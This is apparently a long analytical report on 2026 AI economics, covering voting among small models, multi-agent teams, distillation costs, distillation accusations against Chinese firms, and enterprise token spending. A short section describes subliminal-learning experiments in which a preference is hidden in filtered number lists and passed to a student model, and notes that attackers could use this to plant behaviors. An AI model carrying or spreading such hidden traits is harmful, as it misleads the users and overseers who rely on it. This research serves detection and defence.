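### Why long tasks widen the gap

A small difference in accuracy on single questions can become a very large difference in success rate on a long task. This can happen, for example, when one model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, another gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task.

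| Steps in the task | 99.9% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |

The two models score almost the same on a one-question test, but on a 500-step task the better one usually finishes and the other almost never does. Real agents can notice and recover from some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly with task length than in this example. But stronger models also tend to be better at noticing mistakes.

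The same arithmetic also means that small models could catch up. If small improvements at each step make such a large difference, a cheap way to correct errors at each step could make a weak model reliable. This is the main technical argument for using small models in groups.

### Splitting, sampling and voting

A group of models can improve on one model in a few ways. Decomposition splits a job into smaller ones, which are easier and need less context. Repeated sampling collects several answers to the same question, from copies of one model or from different models. The hard part is choosing among those answers, whether a person or an automated method does it.

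Picking out the correct answer is easy if a program can check it, as when a test suite runs on computer code or a proof checker on a proof. One correct attempt is then enough, and the best-of-many effect is a real gain, because the user can tell which attempt worked. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts 88% of the time, by the same calculation as for the twenty guessers. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

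Without a checker, the usual method is to vote. Take yes-or-no questions that each model answers correctly 70% of the time. If the models err independently, five of them reach a correct majority 84% of the time and eleven do so 92% of the time. With enough voters, the majority is almost always right. Below 50%, voting backfires: with models that are right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time and a majority of eleven 25%. (With more than two options, the right answer needs only to be more common than any single wrong one.)

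Independence is a strong assumption. In a simple model of correlated errors, all voters give the same answer half the time, as if they were one voter, and answer independently the other half, so the correlation between any two voters is 0.5.

| Number of voters, each 70% accurate | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

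When voters' errors are correlated, accuracy cannot rise above a ceiling, here 85%, however many voters are added. A user who pays for a thousandth copy gets almost no extra accuracy.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive use of voting so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work, leading models asked for the whole list of moves mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

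Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers for that move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

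p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of completing all s steps is that number to the power s. With p = 99.9% and no voting, a million-step run is practically certain to fail. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method scales so well.

This works only if the task is split into small steps. If each call handled many moves, two samples would rarely match on the whole sequence, and the number of samples needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

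The team used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes, which took over three million calls, and the system made every move correctly. More advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, because even a perfect one would need a million calls. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which would fit on a laptop, had the lowest projected cost, but the team chose OpenAI's service because it was more reliable than the one hosting GPT-OSS-20B. The record was therefore set with a cheap hosted model of undisclosed size, and the case for a local model still rests on a projection.

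Some errors were correlated even here. When a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen moves was repeated once, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tended to come from muddled reasoning. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

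In the puzzle, the prompt contained a correct strategy, every move had exactly one right answer, and each call needed almost no information about the other million. Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a test of execution and leave "insight", meaning discovering a strategy, to future work. They report promising early experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which the agents also proposed and voted on how to split the problem. Running a payroll or converting a large archive of forms may be close to the puzzle, but designing the payroll system isn't, because nobody can give the agents the list of steps.

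### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, and mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had missed as many as 70% of the questions, independently of the others, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been about 0.02.

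The models also tended to choose the same wrong option. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Across questions, the actual share was spread evenly between 23% and 100%. Some of these questions may have an error in the answer key, in which case the models that agreed were right. But the pattern is so broad that such errors probably don't explain all of it.

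*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used much larger collections of models, including 349 from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and more often if they shared characteristics such as a developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated link. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

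That last finding is a problem for anyone who plans to replace a frontier model with a committee of small ones. As small models improve, each vote is more likely to be right, but the remaining errors are more likely to be shared, so the committee improves less on its best member. The votes that take the fewest computing resources to add are also likely to be the least independent. Several copies of one model on one machine can share each read of the weights, as a data center's users do, while each different model needs its own set of weights in memory.

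### Teams of agents on realistic tasks

In most commercial systems, agents have different jobs and send each other messages, rather than voting on tiny steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) is the most systematic test of such teams. It compares single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. In the first kind, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs. In the second, a lead agent directed the work. In the third, agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate. Teams had at most four agents and the same overall budget of steps as a single agent.

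| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, the single agent scored 34.9% and the best team scored 63.1%. Averaged across all the benchmarks and designs, using a team had almost no effect (−0.3%).

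The agents' traces help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object. A team split these few steps among its members and spent much of its budget on messages about the steps.

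Kim and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table suggests that this is a loose guide, because teams helped enormously with financial analysis but hardly at all with command-line tasks, even though single agents had almost the same success rate on both. Whether the work splits into parallel parts seems to matter more. The statistical model behind the rule explains only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out cases, but it does better at its practical purpose of choosing a design, picking the best one in 87% of those cases.

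The study provides limited evidence about small models. All nine models were closed and hosted, and the researchers compared teams against a single copy of the same model. Someone leaving a frontier system needs to know how a team of weak models compares with one strong model. In the team whose agents worked independently, the final step joined their outputs together without a vote, so that team's poor results aren't evidence against majority voting.

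Teams also use more tokens. Those with a lead agent used 285% more than a single agent, and the combined design used 515% more. If a team of small models uses about four times as many tokens as one frontier model, it saves money only if each token costs less than a quarter as much. Current price gaps are often wider than that, so such teams can save money, but coordination cancels a good part of the saving from cheaper tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger groups that built software applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while the group's total kept rising.

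### Which work a group can take over

A group of small models has a good chance of replacing a frontier model when the work comes in many separate pieces and a single small model usually gets a piece right. Extracting figures from ten thousand invoices is a typical example. Reading a large set of documents for a report, as in the financial tasks, is another, provided that some model in the group can combine the findings. The chances are better if a program can check the results, because the group then needs only one correct attempt per piece and shared mistakes matter less.

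Small models can also carry out long procedures if someone has already written down the steps and each step is simple. The million-step result is strong evidence that modest models can be extremely reliable on such procedures, but it comes from a puzzle, and the method remains mostly unproven on messy office work.

Groups of small models help little when each step depends on everything before it, because splitting up the work adds messages and loses context. They also can't be relied on to solve problems that none of their members can solve, or to make judgments that nobody can check and that the members are likely to get wrong together. For now, they can't be relied on to find the strategy for a task either. Users pay frontier prices for these kinds of work, so groups of small models compete mainly for the routine part of a frontier model's work.

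The natural response to a high price is therefore a mixed system, in which small models do the routine pieces and a frontier model makes the plan and handles the exceptions. In the Stanford simulation, even perfect routing sent 19.3% of queries to the large model, and the queries were only single questions. A user who loses all access to frontier models has to accept worse results on the hard parts or give them back to people.

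## Distillation and the dependence of small models on frontier training

Many of the small models that could take over routine work learned part of their skill from larger ones. A shock to frontier developers could therefore also set back the small models that users would switch to. The size of the setback depends on whether small models need a steady supply of better large models to learn from or can keep improving without them.

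### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skills the student should learn. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used about 600,000 samples of step-by-step reasoning and 200,000 of other kinds to make small versions of its large reasoning model R1.

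The teacher then answers the prompts, and the developer usually discards answers that are badly formatted or that a program can show to be wrong. Anyone with the teacher's weights can also record the probability it assigns to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. These probabilities are more informative than the word "Canberra" alone because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

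Training then adjusts the student to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss for learning from probabilities goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. For each token, it is

Loss = λ × T² × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) − (1 − λ) × ln q(y)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The "temperature" T flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. At T = 2, for example, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%. The factor T² keeps this part of the loss from shrinking as T rises. The other part is the ordinary training loss, in which q(y) is the student's unflattened probability for the correct token y. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts.

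Companies that sell closed models generally return only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A student of a closed model therefore learns from written answers, and its loss is −ln q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training.

Finally, the developer tests the student on problems that were not in the training data. Wani and colleagues at Lenovo used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

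### What an 8-billion-parameter student costs

Wani and colleagues compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a student model that DeepSeek made from it. They estimate that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and generating text takes two. The last column below uses Verma's assumed price of $4 an hour to rent an H100.

| Work | H100 hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens | 1,263,000 | $5.1 million |
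| Generating the teacher's answers | 601 | $2,400 |
| Training the student on those answers | 21 | $84 |

Distillation thus takes about 622 GPU-hours against nearly 1.3 million, which Wani and colleagues describe as "over 2,000 times more compute-efficient". That makes it very cheap for a developer who gets both the student and the teacher for free, but the 622 hours don't include the original training of either model. DeepSeek started from a Qwen3-8B that Alibaba had already trained, so the 622 hours add about 0.05% to the 1.3 million instead of replacing them. Wani and colleagues put the teacher's training at another 3.8 million GPU-hours, or about $15 million at the same price.

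The 622 figure is rough. Wani and colleagues guess that each sample has 750 tokens, which seems low for long reasoning. They also assume that the chips reach 38% of their arithmetic capacity, which is normal in training but far above what chips usually reach when they generate text. Both assumptions would make the estimate too low. Counting all of the teacher's 685 billion parameters makes it too high, because the teacher uses only about 37 billion per token. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would still be only about 0.5% of the figure for training Qwen3-8B.

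The benefit varies more than the cost.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B distilled from R1 | 49 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B distilled from R1-0528 | 61.1 | 86 |
| R1-0528, the newer teacher | 81 | 91.4 |

Llama improved greatly, probably because Meta had not trained it to reason at length. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length, and it gained ten points in mathematics but none on the science questions. The distilled Qwen model came within about five points of its teacher in mathematics but stayed 20 points behind in science, plausibly because a small model can learn a method more easily than it can store a large body of facts.

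### The projected gap in training costs

Matsuoka expects the cost of training a frontier model to rise sharply by 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier falls. A frontier training run is assumed to cost $1.5 billion in 2026, and its computation to grow 2.5-fold a year. The price of each operation would fall by 25% a year, or by only 10% if the memory shortage lasts. After four years, the run would cost $1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴, or about $18.5 billion, and about $38 billion if the shortage lasts. Matching the previous frontier, through distillation and further training of a free open-weight model, would start at $40 million and fall by 40% a year to about $5 million. A frontier run would therefore go from costing about 40 times as much as matching the previous frontier to between 3,600 and 7,400 times as much.

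The frontier cost estimate is extremely sensitive to how fast computation grows. These are the costs of a 2030 run at other growth rates, under each of Matsuoka's two price trends.

| Yearly growth in computation | Price per operation falls 25% a year | Price per operation falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $2.4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2.5-fold (Matsuoka) | $18 billion | $38 billion |
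| 5-fold | $297 billion | $615 billion |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives fivefold growth as the actual trend from 2010 to 2022. Matsuoka therefore already assumes a marked slowdown, and it is hard to see who would finance the bottom row. The $18 billion is best read as what a run would cost if developers could still raise the money.

The 40% yearly fall in the cost of copying is also an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If copying still cost $40 million in 2030, a frontier run would cost 460 to 960 times as much.

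Dependence on free open-weight models is a greater vulnerability. At $4 per GPU-hour, training Qwen3-8B from scratch would use the whole $5 million, and an 8-billion-parameter model is far below the previous frontier. Copying stays cheap only if somebody pays to train a strong base model and releases it for free. Alibaba already keeps its flagship Qwen4-Max closed. Cheap copies also make the next frontier training run harder to finance, because they compete for the customers whose fees would fund it.

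### If frontier training stops

If a financial crash or a long chip shortage halted frontier training, students could still improve for a while by learning from existing teachers and the answers developers have already collected. The distilled Qwen model's 20-point deficit in science shows how much students can still learn from a 2025 teacher. The argument for an eventual stall is that this supply would run out. A student trained to reproduce a teacher's answers has no direct way to exceed them, so further improvement would require someone to produce better answers.

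Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, give a reason to expect the opposite. In their model, small developers train on their own and catch up because returns to scale diminish. They start from an empirical formula for how a language model's error in predicting text falls with training computation C:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that more computation cannot remove. Each doubling of C cuts the rest of the error by only about 10%. A developer with a fixed budget gets about 3.9 times as much for its money each year, because hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold. A frontier developer gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year. If both start with $1,000, the formula gives these gaps.

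| Years | Frontier developer's spending | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

No company could spend $110 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, but slower spending only makes the gap smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also tried letting investment growth slow or stop after five years, and the gap hardly changed.

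However, they keep hardware and algorithms improving at the old rates, and a shock severe enough to stop frontier training might slow both. We can calculate how much this matters from the growth rates of hardware and algorithms. If capability depends only on effective computation, a developer with $40 million to spend on each model would match a frontier frozen at a $1.5 billion run after the following times.

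| What keeps improving | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms, at past rates | 2.7 |
| Hardware only, at its past rate | 11 |
| Hardware only, at Matsuoka's shortage rate | 34 |

Whether small models stall therefore depends mostly on whether research into better algorithms continues and whether its results are public. In a follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same MIT group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that frontier companies may keep their methods secret, which would slow everyone else. They add that small developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress falls to zero. On the figures above, catching up could take decades.

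The evidence so far doesn't settle whether small models depend on frontier training. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap on the MMLU-Pro exam between the best models and those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens was narrowing. When they compared models by parameter count, the gap looked constant or even growing, but they call those data inconclusive. The narrowing among cheap models is also weak evidence that they can improve independently, since distillation from frontier models helped improve them.

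Whether small models catch up also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. On a score without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The length of task that a model can finish has no upper limit. In the earlier example, two models get 99% and 99.9% of their steps right, and one mistake ruins the task. The first has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and the second about 693. If both then make a tenth as many mistakes, their accuracy per step differs by only 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.9, but the better model's lead grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200. Small models could therefore catch up on exam questions and short tasks while frontier models keep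 their lead on long agent work.

Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model holds for training with synthetic data or reinforcement learning, because it assumes that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from those two methods.

### If developers close access to outputs

Frontier developers could also keep training new models but stop others from learning from them. They spent much of 2026 trying to do this. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity targeted coding and the use of software tools, but DeepSeek allegedly also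 had Claude grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

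China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "unfounded", and four of the companies did not immediately answer questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. An earlier Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the labs that had distilled Claude.

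Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and that frontier companies use it on their own models. It objects to other companies distilling its models without permission and through false accounts. Anthropic attributes these campaigns to particular companies based on internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data that outsiders mostly can't check. It also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that, in its view, distillation undermines. Still, several American companies and agencies have reported the same pattern, so large-scale distillation probably took place.

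How much the accused companies depend on distillation is much less clear. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. They count exchanges, which are hard to convert into a gain in capability. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its small student models, so they probably explain little of its success. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, about 16 times the number of those samples, could matter a great deal.

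According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic claims that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If this is true, some users who thought they had left a frontier system were still using one, and their service would have worsened as soon as Anthropic blocked the accounts. A downloaded copy of Kimi running offline could not have forwarded requests to Claude.

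Closing access completely would be difficult. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, and one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The company has responded with tools that detect coordinated use and stricter identity checks for students, researchers and startups. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a frontier model. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is harder to stop than direct extraction.

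Even a complete block on distilling closed models would leave open-weight models as teachers. DeepSeek distilled smaller models from R1, whose weights are public. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so makers of small models would lose little at first. The loss would grow if open-weight developers had relied on Claude or GPT and then fell further behind.

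### Faults that pass from teacher to student

A student model is trained to match its teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. Developers can filter out wrong answers in mathematics and programming, where a program can check them, but false historical claims and slanted summaries easily get through. Students of the same teacher are therefore likely to share some of its mistakes, which makes voting among them less effective at correcting errors.

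In 2025, researchers found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up a preference that the output never mentions, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else, so a filter for suspicious words would have found nothing to remove. They then trained a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it for its favorite animal. In one test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and wolves, the share of answers that mentioned the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

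The effect was fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, and its strength depended on the add-on's size. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, it disappeared. It also depended on the opening text that gives the model its standing instructions. The 50.4% came from a student trained and tested with the same opening text ("You are Qwen..."). Without that text in testing, the figure was 12.9%. When the opening text named ChatGPT in both training and testing, it was 97.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

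These results make it unlikely that hidden preferences routinely pass from Claude to a Chinese model, since the experiments used copies of one model as teacher and student. They are less reassuring for the many hobbyists and small firms that adapt open-weight models, because LoRA is one of the most common methods. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to hide a behavior in training data this way, although the channel is unstable. The original study also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, whose methods are not public.

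Distillation passes on a teacher model's safeguards less reliably than its faults. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contain refusals, and a developer who wants a more compliant model can leave those examples out. Filters and account monitoring that run outside the teacher don't transfer. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep its protections. This is plausible, but Anthropic presents no tests of the accused companies' models. Distillers can also add restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

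## Responses to high bills and price competition

In the first half of 2026, many companies spent far more on AI than they had planned. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, attributes this to employees moving from chatbots to agents, which need more computing power, and to AI companies replacing flat subscriptions with billing by the token. When Anthropic moved the software company Workato to token billing, Workato's spending rose sevenfold, according to a digest of the newspaper's coverage by goargulaainews.web.app (2026).

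Some companies had also rewarded waste. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal leaderboard ranked the 250 heaviest users, and some had agents do pointless research for hours to climb it (龙, *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*). Uber spent its full-year budget for two coding tools in four months. It then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, and Meta and Amazon dropped their leaderboards (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). By mid-June, Meta and AT&T were also capping employees' use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*).

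These were extreme cases. In *TokenBudgeting*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) drew on conversations with more than 50 companies. They blamed Meta's and Uber's troubles on poor incentives that they didn't find elsewhere. They also used data from the expense platform Ramp (reproduced by 龙). The top 1% of Ramp's customers spent about $90,000 per employee per year on AI, the top 10% about $7,300, and the median customer $136. Most of the shock therefore fell on a small number of heavy users, probably companies with many programmers. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributed the whole supply crunch of early 2026 to sudden demand from software development.

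Most of the companies that SemiAnalysis spoke to had set hard limits on AI spending, but the amounts varied widely. A large aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 per employee per month, Stripe and Workday about $2,000, and a travel technology company up to tens of thousands of dollars for some positions. The travel company, which spent nearly $10 million a year on AI, also changed its employees' default model from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet, though anyone could still choose Opus.

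### What the surveys measured

The widely repeated figure that 60% of companies were "throttling" their AI spending comes from a June 23 note by Karl Keirstead's team at the bank UBS. The team wrote that about 60% of companies in an earlier UBS survey limited AI spending in some way, mainly by putting guardrails on token use, according to 赵 in *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*. The headline of Caixin's *瑞银：60%的企业正通过设立“护栏”机制控制AI支出* (2026) also refers to guardrails. A company can set a limit and still spend more than it did the year before, so the figure doesn't show that most companies cut back. In August, UBS found that the new attention to cost had not yet reduced spending, according to 赵 in *瑞银企业调研：AI支出依旧强劲，“自建”软件已成趋势，数据管理层至关重要*.

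Later surveys found higher figures. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* (2026), 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. In October, 89% of organizations told the data-software company Cloudera that token costs had made them scale back or redesign their AI plans (Kelly, 2026, *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*). The Cloudera figure combines companies that scaled back with companies that redesigned their plans, and a company that switches to a cheaper model may end up using more AI. McKinsey and Cloudera also sell services to companies with this problem. The surveys are good evidence that cost had become a common worry, but they provide little evidence about which models people moved to.

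### How routing changes a bill

Routing was the main technical response. The legal AI company Harvey gives everyday tasks to GLM-5.2 and lets it call Claude Fable 5 when a task looks too hard, according to ifeng's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), which retells a July Wall Street Journal report. Passing a task to a stronger model like this is called escalation.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 requests a month and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. At the prices given earlier, $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5, the output costs $5,000 if Fable 5 answers everything. Now suppose a router sends 80% of the requests to GLM-5.2 and 20% straight to Fable 5. When GLM-5.2 fails, the company also sends the request to Fable 5 and pays for both answers.

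| Share of GLM-5.2's answers that fail | GLM-5.2 | Fable 5, sent directly | Fable 5, after a failure | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $352 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,352 | 73% |
| 15% | $352 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,952 | 61% |
| 50% | $352 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,352 | 33% |
| 91% | $352 | $1,000 | $3,640 | $4,992 | 0% |

Routing saves money if the failure rate is below 1 − (cheaper model's price / frontier model's price). For this pair, the limit is about 91%, so even a bad router saves money, but the limit is much lower when the prices are closer. Claude Opus cost $25 per million output tokens at the time, so if Opus failed more than half the time, a company that tried it first and Fable 5 second would spend more than one that used only Fable 5.

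The example leaves out input tokens and assumes that both models write answers of the same length. If GLM-5.2 needed three times as many tokens, the saving at a 15% failure rate would drop from 61% to 47%. More importantly, the example ignores the need for somebody to notice the failures. In Harvey's system, the cheap model itself judges whether a task is too hard, and an overconfident model would give a wrong answer without adding to the bill. 赵, drawing on the UBS note, argues that companies should compare the cost per successful result, and that by this measure an expensive model that succeeds on the first attempt can beat a cheap one that needs several.

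Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that building a web browser from scratch cost slightly over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with its own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 together, according to ifeng. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one project and Cursor profits when customers choose Composer. But the result fits the pattern from the research on groups of models, in which a strong model plans and checks while a cheaper one does most of the work.

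### The price cuts of August and September

Prices began to fall in late summer, although the best-known average is misleading. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose almost 20% in May, stayed flat in June (Vercel (2026), *AI Gateway Production Index*), and fell 23.2% in August (Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

The average price per token can fall because models get cheaper or because customers switch to cheaper models. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens but less than 4% of the spending, so their tokens cost at most about a tenth as much as the others. By August, their share of tokens had reached 56%. Even if prices had stayed the same, that switch would have lowered the average by about a third.

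AI companies also cut prices. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which cost its top business customers half as much as their predecessors. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before and promoted it on price, but the new releases erased much of its price advantage within 24 hours, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

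Closed developers mostly cut prices by releasing new models, while the prices of existing open-weight models changed often. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models every day from August 22 to November 19. It counted 732 changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Only 6% of the closed models changed price. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its providers have to compete with one another, but a closed model usually has a single price list. Suppliers can also give discounts that don't appear in list prices. The customer-service company Pylon received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one AI supplier in the first seven months of the year, ifeng reports.

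Frontier developers also sell cheaper models. In June, output from Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of Fable 5. These models let a developer keep customers who no longer want to pay frontier prices. Some of the shift to smaller models therefore happens within the same few companies and doesn't appear in figures on open-weight use.

### What the OpenRouter data show

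The most detailed public data on these choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access about 400 models. Matsuoka reports that models priced under $1 per million input tokens received 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 and 41% in June. Selland (*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, 2026) collected about six weeks of data from early August and found that roughly 80% of tokens went to models under $1 and only 3.3% to models at $5 or more. The increase from 41% to 80% partly reflects the change from counting requests to counting tokens, since an agent's request can contain many times as many tokens as a chat message.

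By Matsuoka's figures, Chinese open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 60% by July 2026. Matsuoka says they passed half in early 2026, but Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes them as growing from a small fraction in March. In early December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash held the top three places in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth.

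In late May, Anthropic received about 42% of the money spent on OpenRouter but processed only about 11% of the tokens. It therefore earned nearly six times as much per token as other providers did on average. Many users evidently thought the higher price was worth paying for some of their work.

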